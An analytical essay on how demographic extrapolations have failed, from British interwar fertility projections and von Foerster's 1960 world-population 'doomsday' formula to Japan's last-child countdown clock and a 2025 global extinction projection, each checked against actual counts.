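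The economist Richard Easterlin had another theory to explain the baby boom, that people have more children when they earn more than they grew up expecting. Small generations would have large families because they faced less competition for jobs, and large generations would have small ones. In 1978 he used this cycle to predict another baby boom in the mid-1980s. American fertility did rise, from 1.83 in 1980 to 2.07 in 1990, but by much less than in the earlier boom, when fertility rose more than 75 percent in many countries.

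Charles and Leybourne could not have found any of these changes in the birth rates they had. A falling TFR combines the effects of decisions about whether and when to marry and how many children to have. Extrapolating it assumes that all of these will keep moving in the same direction, or at least that any changes will cancel out.

### The American baby boom

American demographers also treated the boom as a temporary break in a downward trend. Dudley Kirk, whom Van Bavel quotes, wrote in 1942 that the rise was "a temporary reaction to improved economic conditions". The sociologist William Ogburn took a similar view in 1943, after eight years of rising birth rates. In November 1945, the Wanganui Chronicle's *Population of England* still reported that England and Wales might have only 14 million people within a century unless interwar trends were reversed.

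In 1937, Wood was reasonably cautious about drawing conclusions from a few years of higher births. Each additional year of high births made them harder to dismiss as an anomaly, yet around 1950 most experts still expected a return to the low rates of the 1930s.

In 1947 the US Census Bureau published a range of possible future populations. According to Wyman's *The Projection Problem* (2003), the actual population exceeded the top of that range within three years. The Bureau raised its projections in 1950, but Davis calculated that births over the next decade still exceeded the highest projection by 2.1 million.

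By 1960 the boom had lasted so long that it had become the trend. Davis saw no sign that Americans' preference for early marriage would soon weaken, and he expected more births in the 1960s than the 40.5 million of the 1950s, but there were about 39 million. The boom ended around 1964, and in 1975 the population was below the lowest figure the Census Bureau had forecast four years earlier.

Davis also shows that a long period of good fit doesn't guarantee that a forecast will stay accurate. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted an S-shaped curve to the American population, in which growth gradually slowed to a halt. The curve stayed fairly close to the census counts through 1950, but the 1960 count was far above it.

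British officials made similar errors when they projected the population for 2000, with some projections too high and others too low. The figures below come from Hardcastle and from Radical Statistics, a group of British statisticians. The projections cover different areas, so the last column gives the actual population of the area each one covers.

| Projection made | Area | Projected for 2000 | Actual |
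|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Great Britain | under 53 million | about 58 million |
| 1962 | Great Britain | 68 million | about 58 million |
| 1968 | United Kingdom | 70.3 million | 59.6 million |
| 1975 | United Kingdom | 59.6 million | 59.6 million |

In six years, the projection for Great Britain went from 5 million too low to 10 million too high. Immigration was a major political issue in the late 1960s, but Radical Statistics considers it a minor factor in these projections compared with mistakes about the birth rate. The 1975 projection was exactly right for 2000, but partly by luck, since it was 0.6 million too high for 1990.

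### Low fertility came back

The TFR in England and Wales was 1.44 in 2023, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, and 1.41 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 1938. The 2024 rate is about a fifth below the British rate of 1.79 in 1935. Charles and her colleagues were right that fertility could stay below replacement without a war or a depression, but they were wrong about how fast it would fall and did not expect three decades of higher fertility first.

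Population momentum from those decades kept births far above Charles's lowest scenario even after fertility fell again. In the February 1937 debate, the MP Ronald Cartland said births would stop exceeding deaths within three years. The Centre for Social Justice expected deaths to exceed births in England and Wales from mid-2026.

In 1936 Carr-Saunders wrote that if every child were wanted before conception, reproduction would probably be 50 percent below replacement, and that someone might invent a perfect contraceptive "any day". Contraception is now far more reliable, although not perfect, and fertility in England and Wales is about a third below replacement. A few places have reached the level he predicted. The TFR in 2024 was 0.95 in Cambridge and 0.97 in Brighton and Hove, but both cities have many students, who often have children later and somewhere else.

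## The world, 1960: a growth curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In November 1960 the journal Science published a formula for the world's population that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted it to population estimates going back to the time of Christ. The formula extended a rise in growth into the future. The lowest projection of 1934 had made the same error in the other direction, extending a fall in birth rates until England and Wales were nearly empty.

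Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, give the number of people *N* at date *t* as

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The bracket is the number of years left until 2026.87, a date in mid-November 2026. As it shrinks towards zero, the formula divides 179 billion by a smaller and smaller number, and the result grows without limit.

### Why the curve has an endpoint

Exponential growth never reaches infinity on any date. A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years and is about 400 million times as large after a thousand years, but it is still finite.

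A population curve can reach infinity at a fixed date only if the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population gets larger and its members compete for food, which produces an S-shaped curve that levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature, which may improve its living conditions and speed up its growth. They had some reason to drop the usual ceiling. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* reports that Raymond Pearl, whose S-curve for the United States had just failed, and others had also set ceilings for world population, and that the population passed one after another.

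In the fitted formula, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people, so a population twice as large grows at about twice the percentage rate. Each doubling then takes about half the remaining time. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445 instead of 0.50, which doesn't agree with its own exponent.) Starting from 2.8 billion at the start of 1960, with 67 years to go, the population doubles by late 1993, then again by spring 2010, autumn 2018 and late 2022. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 67 years.

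The resemblance to a birth rate extended to zero is closer than it looks. If the exponent were exactly 1, the assumption about growth would be

*dN*/*dt* = *aN*²

where *a* is a constant. This is the same as saying that 1/*N* falls by *a* every year, in a straight line. Multiply 1/*N* by the earth's land area and the result is land per person. With the paper's figure for land area, the formula gives each person 4.9 hectares in 1960 and takes away roughly 0.07 hectares a year, so nothing is left after 67 years. The infinite population is a straight line extended to zero.

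### The formula and the actual population

The table gives the formula's value at the start of each year. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) puts the actual population in 1960 at roughly 3 billion. The totals for 1974 and 2022 come from *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the 2005 total from *Population Equation* (Dahl, 2005), and the latest from *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The population grew throughout, so the totals for 2005 and 2022 are also upper limits for 2000 and 2020.

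| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | under 6.5 | 3.7% |
| 2005 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.5% |
| 2020 | 27 | under 8 | 14% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 | 20% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For more than three decades the formula did not look alarmist at all. In 1974 the world had half a billion more people than it gives. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the comparison for years, published an article in Science in 1987 with the title "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists beside the original. The population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the paper and its doomsday, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

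But the growth rate had peaked long before that, in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The acceleration the formula assumes therefore ended within a decade of its publication. The totals didn't show this at first because the population had moved ahead of the formula's curve. From 1960 to 1974 it grew by about 2 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in the formula. From 1974 to 2005 it grew by an average of 1.6 percent a year, compared with 2.8 percent in the formula, but the curve still took about twenty years to overtake it. Someone who checked only the number of people in 1987 would have concluded that the formula was still accurate, even though the growth rate was already falling and the formula required it to rise every year.

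The later rows of the table could not have come true in any case. World population growth had sped up because death rates fell quickly while birth rates stayed high. Around 1960, Hart writes, there were 32 births a year per 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population would have grown by 3.2 percent a year if nobody had died. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 1996, so birth rates would have had to rise even if nobody had died.

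Population growth rates could not have kept rising for long. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each had a baby every year, and nobody died, the population would grow by 25 percent a year. The formula passes this rate at the end of 2022, four years before its endpoint. From the middle of 2025, the population would have to double in less time than a pregnancy lasts.

### Two thousand years of data and a 7 percent error

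Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, mostly from encyclopedias, almanacs and statistical yearbooks, and left out any that seemed to be copied from one another. They then chose the three numbers in the formula that brought the curve closest to the estimates. The curve typically missed by about 7 percent, which is impressive for such a simple formula over such a long time.

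Over those centuries, however, growth had sped up overall. A curve that accelerates forever fits such data well, but so does one that accelerates until 1960 and then slows. Because the estimates ended in 1958, there was no way to tell from them which curve was right. Past growth was also less smooth than the curve. *Global population*, an analysis of estimates from the end of the last ice age to 2023, finds that growth changed its pattern several times, including around the fall of the Roman Empire. The curve was fitted to only 24 points and typically missed them by 7 percent, so it could fit the data without capturing such changes.

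The paper's strongest argument for its date was that it extrapolated only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is correct in years, since the 69 years from 1958 to November 2026 are about 4 percent of 1,958. But according to the formula, the population doubled fewer than five times between the birth of Christ and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. Measured by population change, almost all of the curve therefore lies outside the data.

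The authors also calculated that Charlemagne, using what he could have known about the world's population, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured against the authors' own predicted date, so the fact that they shrink doesn't show that the method was becoming more accurate. It shows that the older population estimates lie near the same curve as the newer ones, which the 7 percent had already shown.

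The stated margin of error, plus or minus 5.5 years, has a similar limitation. It covers the uncertainty in the date that comes from the scatter of the estimates around the curve, but not the possibility that growth would stop following this type of curve, as it later did.

The 1960 paper itself shows that a growth formula can fail when extrapolated too far. The authors ran theirs backwards, more or less for fun, and got 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. But the formula put the date when the population was one, a hypothetical Adam, at 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. They explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back. They did not apply the same caution to the four years before doomsday, when their assumption would have required more babies than women can have.

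### How seriously the authors meant it

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date of 2026.87 is rounded to a hundredth of a year, so it can mean any day from 12 to 16 November. With the stated error, the range runs from 2021 to 2032.

The rest of the paper is harder to interpret. According to its subtitle, the number of people becomes infinite only if growth continues as it had over the previous two thousand years. The paper's best-known line, that readers' great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death", omits this condition. A draft of the joke used "choke" instead. According to *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), a historian's account based on von Foerster's papers, he had trained as a magician in Austria and never stepped out of the role in public.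 When Science sent him a letter it planned to print, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke too.

In the last part of the paper, von Foerster and his co-authors proposed preventing this outcome with a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. People were living longer and nobody wanted to reverse that, so the control had to act on births. The birth rate would have to fall by about half, to an average of just over two children per family. The authors expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. They listed proposals such as legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and added that emigrants to space could not be given a permit to return.

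The birth rate did fall by half. Hart puts it at about 16 births per 1,000 people now, with an average of 2.2 children per woman, down from five. Some governments limited family size, as China did with its one-child policy, but there was never a worldwide control mechanism. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the formula, though the paper did consider smaller families as something society would have to impose or engineer.

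MacEachern found a long letter in von Foerster's files from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in Time and was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that overpopulation would soon stop being a problem if women could have only the children they wanted, but that doctors offered them "half safe" birth control and the law gave them no way to end an unwanted pregnancy. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it, which suggests that he favoured choice over coercion, though the paper leaves the question open.

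The population kept growing even though the birth rate halved, which the paper's arithmetic implied would hold it steady. The birth rate took decades to fall, and the death rate also fell by about half, from roughly 16 per 1,000 (if the paper's calculation was right) to about 8 today. Population momentum accounted for the rest of the growth. The authors were largely right about food. DeGeurin credits them with seeing that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed, at a time when many people expected mass famine.

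### From the letters of 1961 to the reassessments of 2026

Much of the press took the paper's forecast literally. Time presented von Foerster as the latest person to announce the end of the human race, with "earnest and scholarly equations". In New Zealand, Keay, a physicist at the University of Canterbury, told newspaper readers in October 1961 that, according to a recent forecast, there would soon be "standing room only". By the formula, each person would have had at least a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the population became infinite.

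Scientific readers wrote to the journal in response. *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), published that March, contains letters from six correspondents and a reply by the three authors. It fills eleven pages, more than twice the length of the original paper. A second batch of letters followed, and in April 1962 the authors published another reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

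As a projection, the 1960 calculation was nearly beyond dispute. But "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also claimed to "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years" and expressed "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations. Both claims are forecasts, even though the paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on past growth continuing.

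In 2026, Science published Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, which revisits the paper. Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and had his support as a young researcher, responded in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. Rocha (2026) says Birchenall acknowledges the model's novelty, early successes and eventual failure but overlooks the humour. In Rocha's view, von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026, and his larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself, and that humanity should act on population growth before the planet's limits did.

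Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster, so his account of the intention deserves some weight, and the pages on the peoplo-stat support the part about acting in time. But the paper offers two thousand years of past data as grounds for confidence, and does not argue that prediction from such data must fail. MacEachern, who went through the archive, does not think the intention can be fully known. Birchenall's test is fair whatever the intention was, because the formula gave definite predictions for later years that readers could check.

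Physicists still revisit the formula, and headlines often omit the conditions on their results. Gizmodo's *The global population could crash by 2064, new model suggests* describes a model by Kostya Trachenko and Alessio Zaccone that returns to the 1960 scenario. Zaccone said in a statement that the crash was "not a forecast" but an illustration of how sensitive populations may be to abrupt change, and that the present course "does not imply imminent collapse".

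## Japan: the countdown to the last child

A clock on a Tohoku University website counts down to the day when Japan will have only one child under 15. The latest date is 5 January 2720. Hiroshi Yoshida, who studies the economics of ageing at the university, built the clock with his colleague Masahiro Ishigaki and has published new dates since 2012.

Yoshida is open about wanting to alarm people. *子ども人口時計* (2025), the clock's web page, calls the date a "thought experiment" meant to persuade people that Japan's falling fertility matters. He got the idea from the National Debt Clock in New York and the Doomsday Clock. Tohoku University's *少子化が進めば1000年後の5月5日のこどもの日は来ない* (2012), the original press release, says that people knew about the low birth rate but felt no urgency. The clock therefore also shows the number of children falling in real time, at first by about one every 100 seconds.

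In a summary of the research project that produced the clock, *A study on a new way of population estimations for public policy*, Yoshida (2012) wrote that economic indicators were more useful than the past trend of the total fertility rate (TFR) for estimating future population.

News reports often presented the thought experiment as a forecast of extinction, as in GlobalPost's *Population clock shows Japanese face extinction in 1,000 years* (2012). Weller (2016), in *This doomsday clock tells you when Japan's sex problem...*, wrote that Japan's whole population would fall to one, although the clock counts only children.

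### From two counts to a date

The calculation needs only the number of children on 1 April in two successive years. Japan had 14.346 million in 2023 and 14.01 million in 2024, a fall of 336,000, or 2.34 percent. Yoshida assumes that the number will fall by the same percentage every year, so after *n* years it is

*N*(*n*) = 14,010,000 × 0.97658^*n*

Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

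*n* = ln(14,010,000) / −ln(0.97658) = 16.455 / 0.0237 ≈ 694 years

That gives a date in the middle of 2718. Tohoku University counted 366 days for 2012, a leap year. Counting 366 days for every year adds almost a year and a half and produces the published date.

A straight line through the same two counts loses 336,000 children every year and reaches zero after about 42 years, around the start of 2066. For Japan to have no children under 15 by then, the last baby would have to be born around the start of 2051. Both curves fit the two counts perfectly, but their endpoints are about 650 years apart.

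They differ much less in the near future. The table compares them with the middle version of the official 2023 projection, from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *日本の人口の推移*. The numbers are millions of children under 15.

| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage | Official projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| 2070 | −1.4 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

For April 2026, the line gives 13.34 million children and the percentage rule gives 13.36 million. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *我が国のこどもの数* (2026) reports 13.29 million, so both were slightly too high. Readers can accept that Japan will have far fewer children in 2040 without believing either endpoint.

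The clock stops at one child because a number that shrinks by a constant percentage never reaches zero. At that rate, going from one child to half a child would take another 42 years. Yet in 2012, when the clock's date was May 3011, Yoshida said that a single child would be left to celebrate Children's Day that year and that "100 seconds later there will be no children left", as GlobalPost reported. The 100 seconds was how long Japan took to lose one child when it had more than 16 million children.

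The projected date also depends heavily on where the countdown stops. With the 2024 figures, Japan would still have 1,000 children in about 2428, and the countdown takes nearly three more centuries to go from 1,000 to one. During that time, the formula applies a national percentage to what would be a few villages, and then a few families.

With 30-year generations, a long-run decline of 2.34 percent a year corresponds to a total fertility rate of about 1.0. Japan's rate was 1.20 in 2023, according to Shibata (芝田) in *日本の少子化対策の推移と考察*. If it had stayed there, by the same arithmetic, the last child would be born about two centuries later than the clock shows.

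### Why the date keeps moving

*2023年版子ども人口時計について* (Yoshida [吉田], 2023) lists the results of every edition up to 2023. The 2024 figures come from the clock's page, and the percentages can be calculated from the counts.

| Edition | Children (millions) | Fall in a year | Percentage fall | One child left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.64 | 130,000 | 0.78 | 4147 |
| 2013 | 16.49 | 150,000 | 0.90 | 3847 |
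| 2014 | 16.32 | 165,000 | 1.00 | 3664 |
| 2015 | 16.17 | 153,000 | 0.94 | 3776 |
| 2016 | 16.05 | 122,000 | 0.75 | 4205 |
| 2017 | 15.71 | 171,000 | 1.08 | 3546 |
| 2018 | 15.53 | 169,000 | 1.08 | 3547 |
| 2019 | 15.33 | 187,000 | 1.21 | 3382 |
| 2020 | 15.12 | 200,000 | 1.31 | 3280 |
| 2021 | 14.93 | 186,000 | 1.23 | 3354 |
| 2022 | 14.65 | 258,000 | 1.73 | 2966 |
| 2023 | 14.35 | 299,000 | 2.04 | 2821 |
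| 2024 | 14.01 | 336,000 | 2.34 | 2720 |

Weller and others gave 3766 as the year in the 2015 edition. This is probably a mistake, since the counts in Weller's article give 3776, as does econlife (2017).

Between the 2015 and 2024 editions, the projected date of Japan's last child moved more than a thousand years closer. Almost all of the change came from the faster yearly decline, which rose from 0.94 to 2.34 percent and cut the countdown from about 1,762 years to 694. The drop in the number of children had little effect. If Japan had still had 16.17 million children in 2024, a yearly decline of 2.34 percent would have taken 700 years to reduce them to one, only six years longer.

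Small changes in the rate of decline move the date most when the decline is slow. Raising the yearly decline from 0.8 to 0.9 percent brings the last child about 230 years closer, while raising it from 2.3 to 2.4 percent brings it only 30 years closer. This is why the date could jump from 3776 to 4205 in one year and fall to 3546 in the next.

The 2012 date was even more sensitive to small changes in the data. The press release that launched the clock gave 3011, not 4147. It compared 16.65 million children in 2012 with 16.93 million in 2011, the figure from the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *我が国のこどもの数* (2011). By May 2012 the bureau had revised the 2011 count to 16.77 million, so the fall was about 120,000 rather than 280,000. A revision of less than 1 percent moved the projected date of the last child by more than 1,100 years. Rounding also affects the date. Yoshida's later table has a fall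 of 130,000, while the bureau's 120,000 would give a date around 4330.

Asia Business Daily's *'Low Birthrate' in Japan, Extinction in 700 Years?* reported that the projected date of Japan's last child had moved 1,427 years closer since 2012. Measured from the date announced in 2012, it had moved only 291 years closer. The yearly decline became much steeper, but the size of the shift depends largely on which version of one old statistic is the starting point.

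### Babies born fifteen years earlier

Migration and deaths aside, the number of children changes each year by the number of births minus the number of children who turn 15. The clock's date therefore depends partly on births fifteen years earlier, and it can move even when the current number of births stays the same.

Japan had 1,062,530 births in 2005 and 1,092,674 in 2006, according to *2022年中の出生率低下と推計人口による臨時子ども人口時計* (Yoshida [吉田], 2023). When the children born in 2006 turned 15, about 30,000 more children left the count of children under 15 than in the year before. Without that difference, the 2022 edition would have projected the last child for around 3090 instead of 2966, so the rise in births in 2006 made the projected date more than a century earlier.

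Much of the coming decline in the number of children would happen even if births stopped falling, because older children outnumber younger ones. In April 2026 Japan had 3.09 million children aged 12 to 14 but only 2.13 million under three. If births held steady at the level of the last three years, the number of children would fall for about twelve years and then settle at around 10.7 million. Any further decline would require births to fall again, which is likely at some point because the number of potential mothers is shrinking.

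The clock's page still lists 2720 as its latest result, but the official counts can extend the series. The Statistics Bureau of Japan counted 13.66 million children in April 2025, 350,000 fewer than a year before, and the fall to April 2026 was again about 350,000 after revisions. Under Yoshida's rule, the projected date is roughly 2674 based on the 2025 count and 2657 based on the 2026 count. The date moves closer even though the yearly loss is about the same, because 350,000 is a larger share of a smaller number of children.

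Yoshida also tested what would happen if the decline got steeper. He started from the 1.82 percent fall during 2022 and tried four assumptions about later years:

| Yearly decline from 2024 | Fewer than 10 million children | One child left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 percent | 2044 | 2919 |
| 2 percent | 2042 | 2839 |
| 3 percent | 2036 | 2564 |
| 0.1 points steeper every year | 2038 | 2181 |

The four cases pass the ten-million mark within eight years of one another, but their endpoints span more than seven centuries. Someone planning schools could use the middle column, at least as a warning, but the last column varies too much to be useful for planning.

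In April 2023 Yoshida extrapolated the rate of decline itself, which suggested that the number of children might be falling by more than 10 percent a year within two decades. Japan's age structure makes this very unlikely. The Statistics Bureau of Japan counted 3.17 million children aged 12 to 14 in April 2024, so a little over a million turn 15 each year. Even if no babies had been born in the following twelve months, the number of children would have fallen by about 7.5 percent. For the decline to exceed 10 percent a year, births would have to stop almost completely for several years, or fall by about a tenth every year for 15 years.

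### The fire horse years, 1966 and 2026

Beliefs about the zodiac affect births in Japan as well as in China. In Japan, 1966 was a *hinoe-uma* or "fire horse" year, which comes every sixty years. According to a folk belief, women born in such a year bring misfortune to their husbands. Many couples avoided having a baby, and the TFR dropped to 1.58, as Matsuura (2026) recounts in *Looking Back on 30 Years of Measures to Address the Declining Birthrate*.

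Apart from the drop in 1966, Japan's fertility at the time was close to replacement level. A straight line from a total fertility rate of 2.1 in 1965 to 1.58 in 1966 would reach zero in 1969. Instead, births rose from 1,360,974 in 1966 to 2,091,983 in 1973, according to the City of Amagasaki, and the total fertility rate in 1973 was 2.14.

In 1989 the TFR fell to 1.57, just below its level in 1966, the fire horse year, and this time superstition could not explain the fall. The "1.57 shock", as it became known, convinced many Japanese people that low fertility was a problem. The rate never returned to replacement level. The 1966 and 1989 figures were almost identical but were followed by very different trends, and distinguishing the two cases required knowing why people were having fewer children.

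Extrapolating from a longer period would also have given a poor forecast. The TFR fell from 2.14 in 1973 to 1.26 in 2005, and a line through those points gives 1.04 for 2013 and reaches zero in 2051. But the rate rose after 2005, and it was 1.43 in 2013, according to the City of Yokohama's *少子化の構造と動向* (2014). It has fallen again since 2015, but the 2025 rate of 1.14 was still well above the 0.71 on the line.

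2026 was another fire horse year. Births to Japanese nationals in the first half of the year rose by 0.4 percent to 320,458, the first increase for those months in 11 years, according to Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026). Either far fewer couples now take the superstition seriously, or something else outweighed its effect.

One likely cause of the rise in first-half births is an increase in marriages in 2024 and 2025, since most Japanese children are born to married couples. But marriages fell slightly in the first half of 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan's 1st-Half Births Rise for 1st Time in 11 Yrs* (2026) reports that a broader preliminary count, which includes foreigners' babies, was 0.3 percent lower for January to September than a year earlier. A health ministry official said it was too early to tell whether births would rise or fall over the full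 year.

Extrapolating the increase would be no better than extrapolating a fall. If births rose by 0.4 percent every year from their 2025 level, Japan would again have a million births a year in about a century.

### Official projections were too high

The countdown is a poor forecast, but Japan's official demographers have made large errors by projecting too many births. In 2023 the National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projected that births to Japanese nationals would not fall below 680,000 until about 2040. There were 671,236 in 2025. Liu (刘) notes in *日本新生儿数量及总和生育率创新低* that this was 15 years ahead of the projection.

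In 2012, Japan's official demographers also projected too slow a decline. They expected about 730,000 births in 2030, according to the City of Yokohama, but births had already fallen to 727,277 by 2023. South Korean forecasters also repeatedly projected recoveries that did not happen.

The 2023 projection has three versions, which differ in where fertility eventually settles:

| Version | Long-run TFR | Population in 2070 |
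|---|---|---|
| High | 1.64 | 95.5 million |
| Middle | 1.36 | 87.0 million |
| Low | 1.13 | 80.2 million |

Japan's TFR was 1.14 in 2025, already almost down to the low version's long-run level. The middle version can still be right about the distant future, but only if fertility rises by about a fifth. Shibata points out that the middle version's assumption was also higher than the actual rate in 2023.

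Simple extrapolation would have done better over these few years. A straight line through births in 2016 and 2021, both known when the institute published its projection, gives 679,000 for 2025, about 1 percent too high. A line from 2011 to 2021 gives 716,000, so the close match depends partly on the choice of years. The first line also reaches zero births in 2046. Its accuracy over four years is a good reason to take the decline seriously, but it is very weak evidence that births will reach zero by then.

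Even a forecast for the current year can be wrong if it extrapolates from only a few months of data. In May 2025, preliminary figures showed 5.4 percent fewer births in January and February than a year before. Takuya Hoshino, an economist at the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, calculated in *出生数減少はまだ止まらない* (星野, 2025) that if births kept falling at that pace, Japan would have about 650,000 in 2025, fewer than the 658,000 in the low version of the official forecast. The actual number was about 21,000 higher than his calculation and 13,000 higher than the low version.

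Japan's births fell by 5.0, 5.6 and 5.7 percent in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but by only 2.2 percent in 2025, as Hoshino (星野, 2026) shows in *出生数はそろそろ下げ止まるのか？*. Second children accounted for the largest drop in 2025, so even if the recent rise in marriages leads to more first births, total births may not recover unless more of those couples have another child.

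## The world, 2025: a forecast of human extinction by 2394

The Japanese countdown used only two counts of children and a percentage. Swanson and Tayman (2025) applied a more serious method to the whole world in *Human Extinction* and got an earlier date. They calculate that nobody will be alive in 2394 if birth rates keep falling as they did between 2019 and 2024. Both men know the field well. Swanson is an emeritus professor at the University of California, Riverside, and Tayman was research director of the San Diego Association of Governments.

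The abstract states the condition, which makes the calculation a projection. But the two demographers also write that extinction will happen, and that they disagree with Henry Gee only about the date. Gee wrote in a 2025 book that humanity has less than ten thousand years left. The demographers call a return to fertility above replacement level implausible, so they are partly making a forecast.

### Survival ratios and a child-adult ratio

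Swanson and Tayman used the Hamilton-Perry method, a shortcut version of the cohort-component method that needs only the number of people of each age at two dates. They took US Census Bureau estimates of the world's population in 2019 and 2024 and worked in steps of five years:

1. They calculated how many people in each age group survived. There were 602.0 million people aged 15 to 19 in 2019 and 600.2 million aged 20 to 24 in 2024, so the survival ratio is 0.997. They kept these ratios constant.
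2. They moved every group forward. The 633.8 million people who were 15 to 19 in 2024 become 631.9 million people aged 20 to 24 in 2029.
3. They added children with a child-adult ratio, the number of children aged 0 to 4 divided by the number of adults aged 15 to 44. It fell from 0.1975 in 2019 to 0.1827 in 2024, or by 7.5 percent, and they assumed that it would fall by another 7.5 percent every five years. For 2029 that gives a ratio of 0.169, which means 617 million young children for 3.65 billion adults.

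The table's third column gives the child-adult ratio as a share of its 2024 level. The last column multiplies that share by 2.29, the Census Bureau's estimate of the world's total fertility rate (TFR).

| Year | Population | Child-adult ratio, share of 2024 level | Rough TFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion | 100% | 2.3 |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion | 46% | 1.05 |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion | 21% | 0.5 |
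| 2174 | 363 million | 10% | 0.2 |
| 2224 | 16.7 million | 4% | 0.1 |
| 2274 | 273,161 | 2% | 0.05 |
| 2324 | 1,694 | no births | 0 |
| 2374 | 4 | no births | 0 |
| 2394 | 0 | no births | 0 |

The population falls by only 6 percent in the first fifty years because population momentum first carries it up to nearly 8.8 billion in the mid-2040s. It then falls by 63 percent in the next fifty years, and by 87, 95 and 98 percent in the three fifty-year periods after that. In the Japanese countdown, the number of children fell by a constant percentage, but here the number of children per adult does, while the number of adults falls too. This ratio drops by roughly a third over a generation of about 27 years, so each generation is a smaller fraction of its parents' generation than the previous one was.

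The same steps give a population of about 5.2 billion in 2099. The Census Bureau projects 10.9 billion for 2100, more than twice as many, although both calculations start from its data.

Swanson and Tayman also used United Nations data and got an extinction date of 2430. In a separate scenario, births stop everywhere in 2024. The population falls to 4.5 billion by 2064 and 28 million by 2124, and the last people die by 2134 because the method assumes that nobody lives past 110. This scenario involves little uncertainty, since everyone in it has already been born. Swanson and Tayman consider an end to births unlikely in our lifetimes but do not rule it out, and they mention research on falling sperm counts.

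The paper suggests that extinction could come earlier in both scenarios, around 2359 in one and 2089 in the other, because nobody under 65 would be left to look after older people.

### The extinction comes from the trend

The Hamilton-Perry method normally keeps the latest child-adult ratio constant. If Swanson and Tayman had done that, their forecast would not have ended in extinction. Under their survival ratios, 1,000 young children eventually add 5,824 to the combined count of the six age groups between 15 and 44, because the survivors are counted once in each group. At the 2024 ratio of 0.1827, that total gives 1,064 young children. Each generation would be about 6 percent larger than the one before, so the population would grow slowly and indefinitely.

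The forecast of extinction depends entirely on multiplying one number by 0.925 every five years, 55 times, until no children are left. The survival ratios and the age structure, which are the well-measured parts of the calculation, do not lead to extinction.

One way to check such an assumption is to look at the fertility rates it implies before 2394. By about 2070 the average woman in the world would have as many children as the average woman in Japan in 2025, when the Japanese TFR was 1.14. That forecast is bold but not absurd. By about 2100 the world average would be below Taiwan's 2025 TFR, which HKCNA's *今年台灣新生兒估跌破10萬人 生育率全球墊底* (2026) reports as 0.695, the lowest in the world. South Korea's record low was 0.72, in 2023, according to Statista.

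A few cities have had similar or lower rates. The UN estimates Macau's 2024 rate at 0.68, according to Macau Daily Times' *UN warns Macau has one of the alarmingly lowest fertility rates*. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, 2013) reports that Shanghai's registered residents, about three quarters of the city's population, had a TFR of 0.64 in 2003, but it was back up to 0.88 by 2008.

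The projection puts the world's fertility rate at about 0.5 children per woman by 2124, lower than any country has ever recorded. The population of 2.8 billion would include 22 million children under five, and 53 people aged 65 or over for each of those children. The world would have about 4.5 million births a year, compared with 7.92 million in China alone in 2025. By 2224 the world average would be 0.1 children per woman, so at least nine in ten women would never have a child.

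Fertility could fall below its current record lows, as it has fallen below many earlier ones that looked final. Basten and colleagues criticised the UN for exploring no long-run rate below 1.85 when much of Europe and East Asia was already far below that. The record lows alone are therefore only moderate evidence against a world TFR of 0.5.

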